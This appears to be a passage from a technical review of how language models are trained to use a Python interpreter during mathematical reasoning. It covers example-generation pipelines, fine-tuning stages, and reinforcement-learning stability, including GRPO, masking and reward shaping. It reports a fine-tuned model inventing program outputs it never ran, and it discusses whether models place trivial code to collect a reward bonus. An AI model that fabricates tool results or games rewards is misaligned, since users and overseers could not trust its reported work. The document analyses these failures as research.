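The larger reasoning model made at most one call in 400 attempts, so bad code cannot explain its eight-point fall. The only other change was that the prompt now described a tool. The smaller model's four-point fall amounts to 16 of 400 attempts and might be partly chance, but its score also fell from 68.8% to 58.3% on HMMT 2025.

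Cheng and colleagues infer that these models lack a reliable habit of handing a step to the computer and using the result. They also describe the drop as a special weakness of reasoning models, but their own figures don't support this, since the instruction-following model lost nearly twelve points. Nobody has shown why describing a tool hurts a model so much when the model doesn't use the tool.

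### Writing examples that do not exist yet

The obvious way to teach a model to interleave reasoning and code is to show it good examples, but in 2023 mathematical datasets held solutions in words or in code, and almost none alternated between the two. Gou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write interleaved solutions. They gave it a prompt with a few examples, ran its code, and kept the attempts that reached the right answer without tool errors. Where its first attempt failed, they sampled ten more and kept up to four good ones. This produced 16,000 solutions, covering 98.2% of the training questions in GSM8K and 83.1% of those in MATH, a harder set of school competition problems.

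A smaller model then learned to imitate them. In the notation for trajectories given earlier, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i, c_i \mid q,\, t_1, c_1, o_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}, c_{i-1}, o_{i-1}),$$

and treats the closing text and answer in the same way. The outputs $o_i$ appear only as context.

Imitation is limited here because GPT-4 usually supplied one good solution per problem, and a problem may have dozens. Gou and colleagues therefore added a step they call output space shaping. They sampled 64 attempts per question from the imitating models and kept the correct ones. Wrong attempts are often correct up to some line, so they also cut these off at various points and had a stronger 34-billion-parameter model finish them. This produced 233,000 distinct correct attempts and 69,000 repaired ones, from which they drew up to four per problem. Shaping raised accuracy on MATH from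 40.2% to 44.6% for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 47.4% to 50.8% for the 34-billion-parameter one.

This method stopped working with long-reasoning models. OpenAI does not publish the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so other groups could not use it as training examples. Prompting open models did not produce examples either. *START* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tried plain instructions, carefully designed prompts and worked examples on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, and neither model called Python during its reasoning.

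They got around this by writing part of the model's reasoning for it. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" tend to mark a point where the model reconsiders its approach. After such a word, or just before the model would end its reasoning, they inserted a sentence like "maybe using python here is a good idea", followed by the marker that opens a Python code block, which the model would most likely continue with code.

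The model could then produce its own training examples. Li, Xue and colleagues ran QwQ-32B-Preview on 40,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 coding problems, once normally and once with hints. They kept about 12,000 solutions to problems it solved only with hints. Training on these taught the model to call Python without hints. It then attempted every problem 16 times, and a second round of training used at most one correct solution per problem.

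START solved 20 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 15 for the original model, QwQ. To test whether extra practice alone could explain the gain, Li, Xue and colleagues also trained QwQ on its own text-only solutions to the same questions. That version solved 16. On AIME 2025 it scored 33.3%, below both the original's 40.0% and START's 47.1%. The exams are short, but this is the right comparison, and it clearly suggests that the gain came from using the tool. Inserting hints without any training also helped, though much less than training did.

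START's procedure also works on other models. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reimplemented it with two Qwen3 models and collected 11,360 correct solutions that used Python. One was the four-billion-parameter model that made 0.07 calls per attempt in the test by Cheng and colleagues. That model could evidently write useful code in the middle of its reasoning, but rarely did so on its own.

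### Teaching by removing bad habits

A model that calls Python may still use it badly. In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write trajectories after a single opening hint to solve the problem with several Python calls. The hint raised the share of problems on which it wrote code from 50% to 90%. But they found that the model often worked through a heavy calculation in words before writing the code ("delayed code computation"), and often redid the calculation by hand after the code returned a result ("code result distrust").

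They fixed this by inserting a hint wherever either habit appeared. When the model started a tedious calculation by hand, the hint suggested Python. When it began to recheck a printed number, the hint read "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations." The model could still question whether the program was the right one. In their worked example, an AIME problem about volumes, the two kinds of hint saved about 5,000 tokens. Language models could not place the hints precisely enough, so the group placed them by hand in solutions to 30 old AIME problems. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on those 30 examples, had it attempt 820 further problems, discarded attempts that were wrong or showed either habit, and trained again on the rest.

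These are average accuracies over five benchmarks, all starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model:

| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 77.5% |
| 30, with hints placed by hand | 77.8% |
| 830, filtered for both habits | 81.3% |
| 800, with the opening hint only | 81.8% |

Training on 30 examples left the model's accuracy unchanged but cut its token use by about 30%. Training on 830 raised accuracy by nearly four points, but the model was no more accurate than one trained on the unedited versions. It used 40 to 50% fewer tokens to reach similar accuracy. About half of its code computed something new, whereas the model trained on unedited examples used most of its code to check what it had already worked out (the paper gives both 68% and 82% for this share). Li, Tang and colleagues showed that a few hundred examples can change how a model uses Python,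 but not that running code late, mainly to check earlier work, makes it less accurate.

### A competition pipeline that kept one solution in eighty

Moshkov and colleagues also failed to get interleaved solutions from the strongest open reasoning models, so they looked for a weaker one that still followed instructions. They suspected that heavy reasoning training had made the strong models less responsive to instructions about format. LIMO-Qwen-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model further trained on only about a thousand reasoning examples, wrote code on about half of the problems when asked to. They used it to generate 1.2 million solutions.

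Most of these were poor teaching material, because the code was often irrelevant or only checked a calculation that the text had just done. So another model labelled each code block as a new calculation or a check of earlier steps, and rated it significant, moderate or trivial, depending on how easily a few lines of text could replace it. The group kept only solutions with at least one block that was both new and significant, or with more than half of their blocks both new and moderate. It also dropped solutions with wrong answers or more than two code blocks, which left 15,000 examples, about one in eighty.

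In the next round, QwQ-32B, trained on the 15,000 solutions, wrote 700,000 new ones, of which 260,000 used code and reached the right answer. Another round with an improved model brought the total to 1.7 million. Moshkov and colleagues dropped the filters for novelty and significance in these later rounds because keeping them made the trained models worse. They don't explain why, but strict filtering may matter most when the teacher is bad at using code. With a better teacher, it may mainly discard good solutions, including some where a check was worth running.

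Their competition entry points the same way. It came from blending two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one before it had seen any interleaved examples and one after, by averaging their internal weights in the proportion 30 to 70. The score is the accuracy of the most common answer in 16 attempts, on 256 AIME and HMMT problems:

| Version | Accuracy | Code runs per solution | Tokens per solution |
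|---|---|---|---|
| Before interleaved examples | 62.9% | none | 11,203 |
| After interleaved examples | 66.8% | 2.73 | 15,834 |
| Blend | 69.1% | 0.85 | 12,489 |

The blend ran less than a third as much code as the fully trained version and was more accurate. Training had evidently taught the fully trained version to call Python too often.

Smaller models learned the skill less well. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to finish 40% of its solutions when it used Python, and 2% when it reasoned only in text. On AIME 2024, a single attempt succeeded 52.0% of the time with Python and 61.6% without. The most common answer from 64 attempts was correct slightly more often with Python (83.3% against 80.0%), so Python helped the small model when it finished its solutions. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that small models use tools less consistently.

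### How many calls an example should contain

*CoRT* and the competition pipeline both focus on cleaning examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTER* that how often an example goes back to the interpreter matters more. They worry about what they call interaction collapse, in which a model gives up repeated tool use during reinforcement learning and returns to long reasoning in words with one trivial check at the end.

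They started reinforcement learning from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after several kinds of preparation. With no examples, the model gradually came to use Python very little. When the reward also required at least one call, the model used Python more at first, but then often fell back to shallow checks. Preparing the model with either of two published sets of examples worked no better in the end. Feng and colleagues had made one set by rewriting the calculations in worded solutions as code, and the other contained solutions by a model specialised in programming. In both sets, most examples made only one or two calls, and fewer than 2% made more than ten.

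Zhang and colleagues then built their own set of 45,000 solutions, written by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Every solution had the right answer, and all its programs ran without error. They grouped the solutions by number of calls and put each group through identical reinforcement learning. The 4,000 examples with at least nine calls gave the highest accuracy on AIME 2025, ahead of the full 45,000. The 37,000 with at most five calls came next, and the 22,000 with at most one call came last.

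Zhang and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The model that started from the dense examples kept a more even spread of probabilities over its possible next tokens throughout training, so it kept trying different things while the others settled early. This is plausible, but the example sets differed in more than the number of calls. The best set was also the smallest, so the model took far fewer training steps on it and may have kept more of its original ability. The problems on which the teacher made nine calls were probably also of a different kind, with more to search through. Zhang and colleagues did check that their examples were about as difficult as those of Feng and colleagues, but that does not rule out differences among the subsets. A cleaner test would compare equal numbers of sparse and dense solutions to the same problems.

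Dense examples are costly at first. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 at each stage, for the two sizes of model that they trained:

| Model size | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 19.0% | 59.6% |
| 4 billion | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |

Anyone who judged these examples by the model's score right after imitation would have discarded them. This may be why Moshkov and colleagues did the opposite and discarded solutions with more than two code blocks. Their pipeline had no reinforcement learning, so the score after imitation was the one that mattered.

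A model that learns to call Python frequently also comes to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of a model with up to 50 calls per attempt and another with up to 10. With 256 calls available in testing, the 50-call version scored 83.0% and the 10-call version 77.7%. With only two calls available, they scored 32.3% and 51.5%. Before this training, the model had scored 72.7% with no calls.

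### Choosing a teacher and the problems

Cheng and colleagues compared two models as teachers: GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the model that wrote the *ASTER* examples, and MiniMax-M2.7. The two were similarly accurate. They then trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 16,000 solutions from each teacher and tested the two resulting students on BeyondAIME.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
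|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy, HMMT 2025 | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Teacher's tokens per code block | 137 | 325 |
| Problems on which the teacher ran code | 99.7% | 66.4% |
| Student's calls per attempt | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Student's tokens per attempt | 37,200 | 68,300 |

The student trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions was more accurate than the one trained on MiniMax's, and its solutions were shorter. Cheng and colleagues think GPT-OSS's style is easier to copy. GPT-OSS writes short code blocks that each do one thing, and later blocks build on earlier results because the sandbox keeps variables. MiniMax writes long, self-contained programs that define everything again. A small model is more likely to make a mistake in a long program, and it then uses its tokens on debugging. A long program also requires the model to plan most of the solution in words before it sees any output.

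These reasons are sensible, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. MiniMax also ran no code on a third of the problems, so its student trained on fewer solutions that called Python at all, which could explain part of the difference between 29 calls and one. The result does show that two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students.

The choice of problems also mattered, since an interpreter helps most when the computation is the hard part. Cheng and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem several times with Python and several times without. They kept the problems where Python helped a lot, which they called tool-advantaged. They then tried mixing in solutions written entirely in words and dropping solutions longer than 16,000 tokens. All the scores below are for the four-billion-parameter student.

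| Training examples | Test condition | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 68.8% | 54.3% |
| None | Python | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| Random problems | Python | 69.6% | 52.3% |
| Tool-advantaged problems | Python | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| The same, plus text-only solutions | Python | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| The same, without long solutions | Python | 82.5% | 53.3% |

Together, these choices produce a large gain on HMMT. The group dropped long solutions only to save computing time and was surprised by the effect. They suggest that a student model otherwise learns to copy the length of its teacher's solutions along with their content.

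On BeyondAIME, the choice of examples hardly matters, and no set brought the student with Python back to the 54.3% it had scored before training when reasoning in words alone. Its score rose to 71.3% only after reinforcement learning. On this harder benchmark, then, the examples recovered most of the accuracy lost by giving the model Python and prepared it for reinforcement learning, but they did not by themselves teach it to solve more problems than it could without the tool.

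### What tool examples do to reasoning in words

A student that learns only from interleaved solutions gets worse at working without the tool. On BeyondAIME, the four-billion-parameter model's text-only accuracy fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. All of its attempts finished within the token limit before training, but 44% ran out of tokens afterwards.

In one of these attempts, the problem is to find the smallest positive integer that cannot be written as a sum of exactly 7,263 terms, each a power of two with a plus or minus sign. To try small cases, the model writes a Python program for four terms, although it has no interpreter, and then invents the output. The invented output shows that four terms can make every number up to 30 but not 31. In fact 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31, and the first number out of reach is 171. The invented list also begins with 0, which the program could not have printed because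 it collects only positive numbers. The model accepts the list, invents another for five terms, and infers a false rule from the two. Eventually it repeats a nearly identical line of code more than 1,500 times until it reaches the limit of 81,920 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the loop of writing code and reading a result so thoroughly that it repeats the loop even without an interpreter. Adding text-only solutions to the training set partly repaired this, raising accuracy to 49.0% and cutting unfinished attempts to 19%. About 61% of finished attempts were correct both before and after the change, so most of the lost accuracy seems to come from attempts that never end. This comparison is rough, since the unfinished attempts were probably on harder problems. Reinforcement learning, which also included text-only problems, later raised the text-only score to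 58.5%, above where it had started.

### Form, substance and noise

The remaining choice is how long to train on the examples. Cheng and colleagues tracked the 30-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning and described three stages, which they call form, substance and noise.

At first the model learns what interleaved solutions look like. It calls Python far more often, its accuracy falls, and more of its attempts run out of tokens. In one attempt from this period, the model must count the regions into which ten planes divide space. It sensibly starts by computing the equations of the planes. Then it calls a tool by a name the system doesn't recognise and gets an error. It imports the library again, which works, and repeats the same faulty call. It continues like this for more than 80 calls in a row, then lists triples of planes in words until it reaches the token limit. It has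 learned to retry after an error but not to work out what the error means.

With more training, the number of calls levels off and the calls start to return information that the model uses. In this stage of substance, average accuracy and pass@8 both rise. After that, the model has little left to learn from the examples and begins to copy their incidental features, such as the typical length of the teacher's solutions. Accuracy then flattens or declines.

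To find the best starting point, Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from three saved versions of the model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Training from the first and last versions eventually collapsed, while training from the middle one held up. The first failed because after one pass the model already calls Python constantly and badly, and rewarding only the final answer reinforces whatever behavior happened to accompany correct answers.

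The late failure is more surprising, because after 16 passes the model solved more problems on a single attempt than it had after 8. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between two programs used in reinforcement learning, one that generates the attempts and one that computes the updates. The two should assign the same probability to every token, but small numerical differences arise, and these were about five times as large after 16 passes as after 8. The group attributes the increase to overfitting. The interpreter's output is text that the model did not write, and an overfitted model tends to follow it with tokens that it considers extremely unlikely, which makes the updates unstable.

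They therefore choose the stopping point by pass@k and solution length, not by training loss. The best number of passes was 12 for their four-billion-parameter model, 8 for the 30-billion one and 4 for GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that already used tools well. The whole recipe, including reinforcement learning, raised GLM-4.7-Flash's average score with Python on five benchmarks from 71.6% to 80.3%, so better training can help even a model that already has the habit. The evidence about stopping points is thinner because it comes from three saved versions of one model. The group also found that training collapsed from a good starting point when they reused each batch of attempts for several updates.

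## Learning when to run code from rewards for correct answers

A model trained on example solutions copies its teacher's habits, including how often the teacher runs code and how long its solutions are. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead learns from which of its own attempts, made with a working interpreter, reach the right answer. If running code early helps on some kinds of problem, more of the successful attempts at those problems will do it, and the model should gradually run code early more often on them.

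Several groups showed in 2025 that models can learn to use Python this way. Feng and colleagues first trained their model briefly on example solutions. Li, Zou and Liu skipped this step, as did *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025). However, when models train with an interpreter, accuracy may climb for a while and then collapse, and much of the research tries to explain why.

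### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Each training step starts with the model making several attempts at each problem in a batch, 16 in Li, Zou and Liu's runs and eight in Lin and Xu's. A correct final answer usually earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one 0 or −1.

A reward of 1 on an easy problem is weak evidence that an attempt was a good one, because nearly every attempt gets it. Many groups therefore use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

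$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \eta},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the AIME problem about integers of the form $a+b+ab$, and three of them reach the correct answer, 70. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has −0.77. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula removes the average and the scale. The numbers change with how many attempts succeed:

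| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of this is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 92% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

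*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The upper limit on the learning signal is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem, so it is highest when $p$ is one half. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models with an interpreter on 107 varied reasoning and planning tasks. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by only 3.4 points on average, but the gain was 9.3 points when training started with problems that the model, prompted in several ways, solved only some of the time. The choice of problems therefore matters in RL as it does with example solutions, though for a different reason.

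### The size of each update

The advantage gives the direction of the update, and a second device limits its size. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the model now assigns to token $t$ of attempt $i$, divided by the probability it assigned when it wrote the attempt. In the form that Xue and colleagues use, training maximises the average over problems of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big).$$

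Here $W_i$ is the set of tokens that the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $|W_i|$ is the number of those tokens. The sum skips the tokens that the interpreter returned, an omission researchers call the mask. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct attempt whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.70 has a ratio of 1.4 and a clipped ratio of 1.2. The minimum is the clipped term, so raising the probability further no longer improves the objective, and the model stops moving in that direction. Wrong attempts lack this protection because their advantage is negative, which makes the unclipped term the minimum whenever the probability has risen. If other updates have raised a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and the correction is very large.

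Feng and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO uses a second model to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an attempt, whereas GRPO compares attempts within a group. Bai and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a related method. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how training treats the interpreter's output.

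### Leaving the interpreter's output out of the loss

Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to predict the "70" that Python printed. This would encourage the model to invent outputs instead of waiting for real ones. A failed attempt would be worse, because it would lower the probability of accurate outputs.

Li, Zou and Liu credit the mask with a large gain in stability, because the model is no longer trained to memorise particular outputs. Bai and colleagues trained once with the mask and once without. Accuracy was slightly higher with the mask on all three benchmarks: 42.3% versus 39.7% on AIME 2024, 86.4% versus 84.0% on 500 MATH problems, and 31.6% versus 30.0% on the olympiad-style OlymMATH.

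The mask appears to matter less in supervised fine-tuning, where Hwang and colleagues report that it made no significant difference. This is plausibly because the example solutions are correct and fixed, so learning to predict the code outputs in them wastes a little training but never teaches the model that a true result was a mistake.

### Results with and without example solutions

Feng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model with 32 billion parameters. They rewarded only correct final answers and gave no credit for code that runs, so that the model could not earn reward in ways unrelated to solving the problem. After 400 training steps, it scored 67.0% on AIME 2024. The same starting model, trained first on examples written only in words and then by RL without an interpreter, scored 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

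The example solutions alone had raised the model's score from 26.7% to 40.9%, and RL with the interpreter added another 26 points. The difference in steps exaggerates the saving in computing time, because steps that run code take longer.

By the end of training, the model wrote code for nearly 98% of problems, its programs were almost five times as long as at the start, and its solutions had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Corrections of failed programs became common early in training and then declined, apparently because the model wrote fewer broken programs.

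The next table compares this result with the three that used no example solutions. The last column gives the AIME 2024 score of each group's text-only baseline, or of the best text-only RL model the group lists.

| | Starting model | Examples first | With Python | Text-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | General, 32 billion | Yes | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Xue and colleagues | General, 7 billion | No | 50.5% | 22.1% |
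| Li, Zou and Liu | Mathematical, 7 billion | No | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Mathematical, 7 billion | No | 42.3% | 31.3% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models differ in size and prior training, and other groups trained some of the text-only models on different data. Li, Zou and Liu also tested only one attempt per problem, and their ten-point lead is a difference of 13 problems solved against 10. When Bai and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem from the same model, it averaged 37.9%. Li, Zou and Liu report an average of 62.1% over five benchmarks, but the five scores they list average 56.1%. Using the lower average cuts their lead over the best earlier tool-using model of that size from 14.7 points to 8.6.

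Even with these corrections, models learned to use Python from rewards based only on final answers. In the first 100 steps of Li, Zou and Liu's training run, the share of solutions containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without error. Before training, Xue and colleagues' model scored 51.9% on 500 MATH problems without Python and 18.0% with it.

Xue and colleagues argue that skipping the examples leaves the model with more varied habits. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify correct solutions from their 32-billion-parameter model and from Feng and colleagues' model, which had seen examples. Programs that build on earlier results appeared in 46.5% of the solutions from Xue's model and 18.9% of those from Feng's. Corrections after an error appeared in 38.0% and 25.8%, respectively. But Feng's model was more accurate on AIME 2024, at 67.0% against 59.9%, and the two models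 scored almost the same on AIME 2025.

### Relying on the interpreter

Bai and colleagues' trained model wrote short solutions, usually a brief plan followed by a program. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH, it averaged 34.4% accuracy with about 1,700 tokens per solution, while a long-reasoning model of the same size averaged 44.7% with about 13,800. Code helped a lot in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only slightly in geometry, where the hard part is often setting up the right figure.

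In the first version of their paper, Bai and colleagues also tested the trained model without code execution. It succeeded much less often, and they concluded that it had come to rely on running code as a basic part of its reasoning. They show the drop only as a curve, without giving numbers, and describe the test both as reasoning in text and as removing the interpreter's execution. These are different tests, because a model that still writes programs but gets no results back is at a greater disadvantage than one that has switched to words.

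The 2026 conference version no longer makes the claim. Its text-only curve comes from a separate model that Bai and colleagues trained by ordinary RL. The original finding is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues saw the same dependence after training on interleaved examples alone, but it is weak evidence for how much a model loses.

RL also did little to extend the set of problems a model could solve given many attempts. In the conference version, the model with Python but no RL training matched or overtook the trained one as the number of attempts per problem grew. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, found a similar pattern in a smaller study. They gave a model a calculator and trained it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. One RL method raised single-attempt success from 35.8% to 56.6%, but success within 16 attempts only from 73.7%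 to 74.0%.

Both results suggest that RL alone does not explain the lead that Lin and Xu's tool model kept after 256 attempts.

### Why training collapses

Masking removes the interpreter's output from the training objective, but the output stays in the context and affects everything the model writes afterwards. The model may assign very low probabilities to tables of numbers and error messages because they differ from its own prose. Xue and colleagues traced one attempt through four rounds, and in the first, the model's own tokens had high probabilities. Improbable passages appeared in the second and third rounds, each becoming context for what followed, and the fourth round was nonsense.

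Improbable tokens then make the updates unstable. For a token with probability $P$, Xue and colleagues show that the size of the gradient (the push that training applies to the model's scores for the next token) is proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P + \textstyle\sum_j P_j^2},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens the model could have written. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest thinly. If it writes that token, the square root is about 0.05. If it happens to write one with a probability of 0.001, the square root is about 1.38, which is nearly 28 times as large. The ratio $\rho$ multiplies this, and in failed attempts the ratio has no ceiling.

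Giving one reward for the whole attempt adds to the problem. If an attempt contains two sensible rounds of code but fails in the fourth, every token gets the same negative advantage, including those in the sensible rounds. Training then discourages multi-round work in general, and the model goes back to writing one program or none. Xue and colleagues found that training ran smoothly with a single round of code but had repeated spikes with several.

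Their remedy uses what they call void turns, rounds in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical cases are a half-written program, repeated text, or a response that stops too soon. Such turns are rare in successful attempts. Whenever one occurs, Xue and colleagues leave the whole attempt out of the update. They compared this with several alternatives:

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | 500 MATH problems |
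|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore the tokens with the largest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn, but learn from the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Leave out attempts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Xue and colleagues reported each unstable version's best score within 1,000 steps, which favours those versions, so the gap is convincing. The fourth row suggests that much of the harm comes from blaming good early rounds for a late failure, since stopping at the void turn prevents the nonsense that follows but not this blame. The method discards attempts that have gone wrong but doesn't make the interpreter's output any more familiar to the model, so the underlying cause remains. They also warn that void turns may be a poor warning sign in other kinds of task.

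Bai and colleagues addressed the same instability by limiting the model to two code calls per attempt at first and later raising the limit to four. This gave 42.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.7% when the limit was four from the start and 38.8% when it stayed at two. Some systems run code only after the model writes a particular marker, which it sometimes omits. Bai and colleagues instead ran every complete code block, which added about two points.

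### Updating from fresh attempts

Cheng and colleagues found another cause of collapse, which appeared even with a good starting checkpoint. In their first runs, they split each batch of attempts into four parts and updated the model after each part. After the first update, the remaining three parts were off-policy, meaning they came from a slightly older version of the model. These runs collapsed quickly. Training remained stable when they made a single update per batch and then sampled new attempts from the updated model.

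They attribute this to the interpreter's output, which is off-policy because the model did not write it. Attempts with tools therefore already contain unfamiliar text, and using attempts from an older version of the model adds a second mismatch. Their 30-billion-parameter model has a third source of mismatch because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The program that generates attempts and the program that computes updates can choose different sub-networks for the same token. Recording the choices during generation and replaying them during training improved both stability and the final score.

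Off-policy updates don't always cause a collapse. Xue and colleagues also made several updates from each batch of 512 attempts, using 128 at a time, and their training was stable once they filtered out void turns. Their models were smaller or less capable reasoners and wrote much shorter solutions, so the two results are compatible. The effects of the mismatches may add up, with each one bringing training closer to collapse.

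Xu and Wang's tool-using model deteriorated after about 30 steps with GRPO, which they attribute to groups with nearly uniform rewards and the unstable standard deviation by which GRPO divides. A variant called DAPO removes groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. It discarded 60.7% of the groups and reached 66.0% on a single attempt, the best of their methods. The two runs also used very different clipping widths, 0.001 for GRPO and at least 0.2 for DAPO, so the filter may not account for all of the difference. But Lin and Xu's attempt to change *when* a model runs code showed that the suspicion about the standard deviation is well founded.

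### A bonus that punishes correct answers

Lin and Xu's tool-using model tended to reason at length in words and call Python late, to finish a calculation or check a result. They thought earlier calls would encourage the model to explore, so they added a bonus to the reward. For a correct attempt $i$ that contains code, let $p_i$ be the position of its first call in tokens. The reward becomes

$$R_i = 1 + \delta\cdot\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_i - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{std}(p)},\,-c,\,c\right),$$

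with a negative $\delta$, so an early call earns slightly more than 1 and a late one slightly less. Training soon collapsed.

The following example shows why. All eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the table gives the position of each attempt's first call. The positions have a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,887. Here $\delta$ is −0.1, and the clip is wide enough to have no effect.

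| First call at token | Reward | Advantage after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.159 | +1.59 |
| 2,000 | 1.106 | +1.06 |
| 3,000 | 1.053 | +0.53 |
| 3,500 | 1.026 | +0.26 |
| 4,500 | 0.974 | −0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.947 | −0.53 |
| 6,000 | 0.894 | −1.06 |
| 7,000 | 0.841 | −1.59 |

GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which is 1, so the reward for being correct disappears. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.1, magnifying the bonus tenfold. Four correct solutions get negative advantages. The last one gets −1.59, twice as negative as the advantage of a *wrong* answer in the earlier group with three correct attempts. A smaller bonus would not help, because $\delta$ cancels. With $\delta = -0.001$, the rewards would differ by fractions of a percent, but the advantages would be the same.

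A correct attempt can also fall below the mean reward in a group that includes wrong attempts. If seven of eight attempts are correct, the mean is about 0.875, so a correct attempt with a reward of 0.84 is below it.

Lin and Xu's solution, advantage shaping policy optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage after GRPO has computed it from correctness. For correct attempts that contain code,

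$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\delta\cdot\frac{p_i - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{mean}(L)},\; -k A_{\text{correct},i},\; k A_{\text{correct},i}\right),$$

where $L$ stands for the lengths of those attempts and $k$ is below 1. The adjustment can never exceed a fraction $k$ of the advantage for being correct, so a correct answer always keeps a positive advantage if it had one. Dividing by the average length also avoids the sudden magnification that occurs when all the first calls are close together.

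Suppose six of eight attempts are correct, each with an ordinary advantage of 0.58, and the correct ones average 10,000 tokens with a first call at token 4,000. With Lin and Xu's milder setting ($\delta = -2$, $k = 0.7$), a correct attempt that calls Python at token 1,000 would gain 0.6, which the clip reduces to 0.40, for a total of 0.98. One that waits until token 7,000 would lose 0.40 after clipping, for a total of 0.17. Training would reinforce the earlier call more strongly, but both solutions would become more likely. If all eight attempts are correct, the ordinary advantage and the adjustment are both zero, so the problem in the table cannot arise.

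Training with ASPO was as stable as without it. On AIME 2025, the average first code call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, the number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, and nearly every solution used code. On the exam's last problem, the ordinary model made a median of two calls, and none in four of its 16 attempts. The ASPO model called Python in all 16, with a median of 13 calls, and made more than 20 calls in a quarter of them.

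Accuracy over 16 attempts per problem was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training, which bears on whether late code is a fault. Lin and Xu also read many solutions and found no trivial code placed early to collect the bonus. They give no count, but accuracy and the share of programs that ran without error both held steady, which supports their finding.

### What the final answer leaves out

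A reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the code contributed to it. Suppose a model solves the AIME problem in words, gets 70, and then runs a program that prints 70. In another attempt, it doesn't know how to solve the problem and gets 70 from a search. Both attempts receive the same reward, and training reinforces every token of both, including the redundant program in the first. In a failed attempt, a useful program gets the same low reward as a later mistake in the text.

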